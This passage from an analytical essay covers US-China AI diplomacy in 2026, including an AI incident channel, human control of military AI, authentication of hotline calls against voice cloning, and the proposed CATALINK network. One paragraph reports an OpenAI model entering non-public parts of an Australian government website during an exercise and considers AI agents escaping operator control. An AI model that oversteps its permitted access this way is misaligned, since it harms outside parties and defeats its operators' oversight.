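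Early accounts suggested that the summit produced very little on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that it ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quoted the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as confirming "no specific new AI developments".

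Late that Friday night, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), that listed an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. China published its own list the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side. They agree in substance but differ in wording.

| | White House | Chinese government |
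|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence (SI)" | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agree on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |

The accounts can be reconciled. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before. Greer may have meant that the leaders added nothing to what their negotiators had brought them. Neither text contains binding rules, so "no formal agreement" is still a fair description after the fact sheet.

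The dispute about the name may affect which incidents the channel covers. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" (SI), according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's text never uses the term. Trump wants his government to use it for all AI, but a Chinese official could read "SI incidents" as covering only the most powerful models, which might exclude an ordinary chatbot that misreads a cargo list.

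Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The American account of the working group's November meeting does not mention a signing.

### The November 2026 understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He first referred to "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later during the interview spoke of "major military actions" and of launching a "major military operation". An agreement covering only major actions would leave out most of what military AI does, such as sorting intelligence and suggesting individual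 targets.

The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI rests on a television interview, which is weaker than an agreed text. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. It goes further than the Lima statement because it covers conventional as well as nuclear operations. But it would not have prevented the boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026, because people ordered that boarding.

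The table sorts the American and Chinese steps by what the two governments have actually put into practice.

| Step | Announced | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | November 2024 | A statement by both sides, with no published way to check it |
| Military crisis channels | November 2025 | Working group operating; memorandum promised |
| AI dialogue | May 2026 | Some talks held; no separate date announced for the November exchange as of 17 November |
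| AI incident channel | September 2026 | Still being set up in November |
| Human control of military AI | November 2026 | Described by Bessent, with no details |

### Would an AI incident channel have helped with the ship?

Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

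The channel would be useful if an AI agent escaped its operators' control. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website during an internal exercise. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company and might have suspected the American government. Washington could have explained what had happened through the channel if OpenAI had told it first.

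In the ship case, the mistake was in an American report, and the Americans who believed it did not know there was an AI incident to announce. They were already cancelling the boarding when they found out. An alert to Beijing then would have been honest, but it would have prevented nothing and caused some embarrassment.

A call could have helped earlier if the Americans had asked about the cargo, although a bare question would have achieved little. China would have denied carrying nuclear parts whether or not the ship had any. A request to inspect the cargo at the next port would have been more revealing, because an innocent owner has less reason to refuse. Suppose that China would accept in 80% of cases where the cargo was harmless, and in 10% where it was not. Starting from the earlier illustrative estimate of a 33% chance of nuclear parts, or odds of 1 to 2, acceptance would give

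$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{0.10}{0.80} = \frac{1}{16}$$

or a probability of about 6%, even before anyone opened a container. A refusal would raise it to about 69%. China might refuse on principle, however, which would make a refusal less informative, and the question would also warn a guilty crew to throw the evidence overboard.

The channel would have been most useful if the boarding had gone ahead. The other side would be more likely to believe an immediate admission that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo if both sides had already used the channel to report smaller errors honestly, which is a good reason to start using it for minor incidents. An existing military line could carry the same message, though, and would reach the officers whose ships were nearby.

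### Proving who is calling

On 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. American diplomats helped establish that the call was a hoax. The caller needed only a plausible manner because staff skipped the usual checks in the crisis. Voice cloning now makes such an impersonation far easier, and a live video call would no longer prove the caller's identity.

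The remedy is to authenticate the caller by something a forger cannot copy, rather than by voice. The 1963 hotline used reels of random key tape, which each country delivered through its embassy. The machines combined each character of a message with the next character on the tape. Without a copy of the tape, an outsider could neither read a message nor write one that would decode into sense.

That method keeps a message secret but does not fully protect it from alteration. In a simplified version with letters numbered from 0 to 25, the sender adds a key letter *k* to each message letter *m*:

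$$c = m + k \pmod{26}$$

An attacker who knows that a word is "NOT" can turn it into "NOW" without learning the key, by moving the last coded letter forward three places. The receiver subtracts the key as usual and reads "NOW".

Modern systems therefore add an authentication code. A secure call or message between two capitals could work like this:

1. Officials exchange secret keys in person, well before any crisis.
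2. When a message arrives, the receiving terminal sends back a random number that it has never used before.
3. The caller's terminal calculates a short code from the secret key, the random number and the full message.
4. The receiver makes the same calculation. If even one letter of the message has changed, the codes will not match.

The random number stops anyone from replaying a recording of an earlier, genuine message. With a 128-bit code, a forger who guessed would succeed about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. AI doesn't improve those odds, because they don't depend on how convincing the message sounds.

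A correct code proves only that the sender's terminal held the key. The president may not have approved the message, someone may have seized the command post, or a fake may already have deceived the president. If a message could start or stop a war, the receiver should also confirm it by a separate route, such as an ambassador who goes to the foreign ministry in person, so that a forger would have to defeat both routes.

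An authentication procedure for calls is useless if leaders bypass it. Ministers like to use their own phones, and in 2025 an impostor with a clone of Marco Rubio's voice used an ordinary messaging app. Governments need a rule that no military decision may be based on a call made outside the authenticated system.

### CATALINK

Most hotlines connect two countries. The nine nuclear-armed states form

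$$\frac{9 \times 8}{2} = 36$$

pairs, and many of those pairs have no dedicated line. A crisis can also involve several of them, as a war over Taiwan or Korea might.

The Institute for Security and Technology, the American non-profit where Kelly and colleagues work, has proposed CATALINK, a resilient global communications system meant to prevent conflicts from starting or growing. It would add to existing hotlines. Leaders would use a simple device to send short, authenticated messages, which would travel over several kinds of link so that they could still get through if an attack had damaged the ordinary networks. The designers favour open hardware and software, which rival governments could inspect for hidden access.

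The case for such a network is strongest in the hours after fighting begins, when cables and satellites may fail and leaders may most want to stop. It would also give smaller nuclear states a hotline without 36 separate negotiations. But governments would have to trust whoever issued the keys, and one flaw in a shared design could affect everyone. A working line also doesn't ensure that a government will answer, as China's refusal to take Austin's call showed. No nuclear-armed state is known to have adopted the network, so claims about how it would perform in a crisis rest on engineering arguments.

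### Lies, silence and delay

The obvious objection to hotlines is that the other side may lie. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended their risk reduction centres to cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 the United States used that channel to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Russia acknowledged the message and sent a denial after the election. American investigators later concluded that Russian military intelligence had hacked Democratic Party organisations to influence the election.

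A denial of this kind, like Iraq's statement about its tubes, carries almost no information. Calls are useful when they contain something the listener can check, as Johnson's message about the aircraft did, or when a misunderstanding would hurt both sides. For example, a state that has fired a missile by accident badly wants its neighbour to believe it was an accident. Hotlines therefore work much better for mistaken triggers than for pretexts such as the Mainila shelling of 1939, where the attacker had no interest in the answer.

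A government's refusal to use a hotline is harder to overcome. Kurt Campbell, an adviser to Biden on Asia, complained in 2021 that a hotline to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room. Some Chinese officials have compared crisis channels to seat belts for a speeding driver, and fear that the United States would patrol closer to China's coast if it felt safer doing so. The argument has some logic, but it applies only to risks taken deliberately, so it is not a reason to leave an accident unexplained.

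Routine notices partly avoid the problem, because duty officers can send and receive them without a political decision to talk. The new memorandum could require each military to acknowledge a message within, say, 15 minutes, even if the substantive reply took longer. The receiving military would concede nothing by doing so, and the sender would at least know that the message had arrived. Folding AI talks into trade negotiations makes the channel less reliable, because a quarrel over tariffs could close it.

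An attacker might also use a call to gain time, sending reassurances while it moves its forces into position. During the call, however, the defender can still disperse its aircraft, keep its sensors running and set a deadline for an answer. Delaying a reprisal by an hour to talk usually does little harm. But if a missile appears to be ten minutes away, a call could use up all the remaining time, and the officers on duty would learn more from a notice of a planned launch received the day before.
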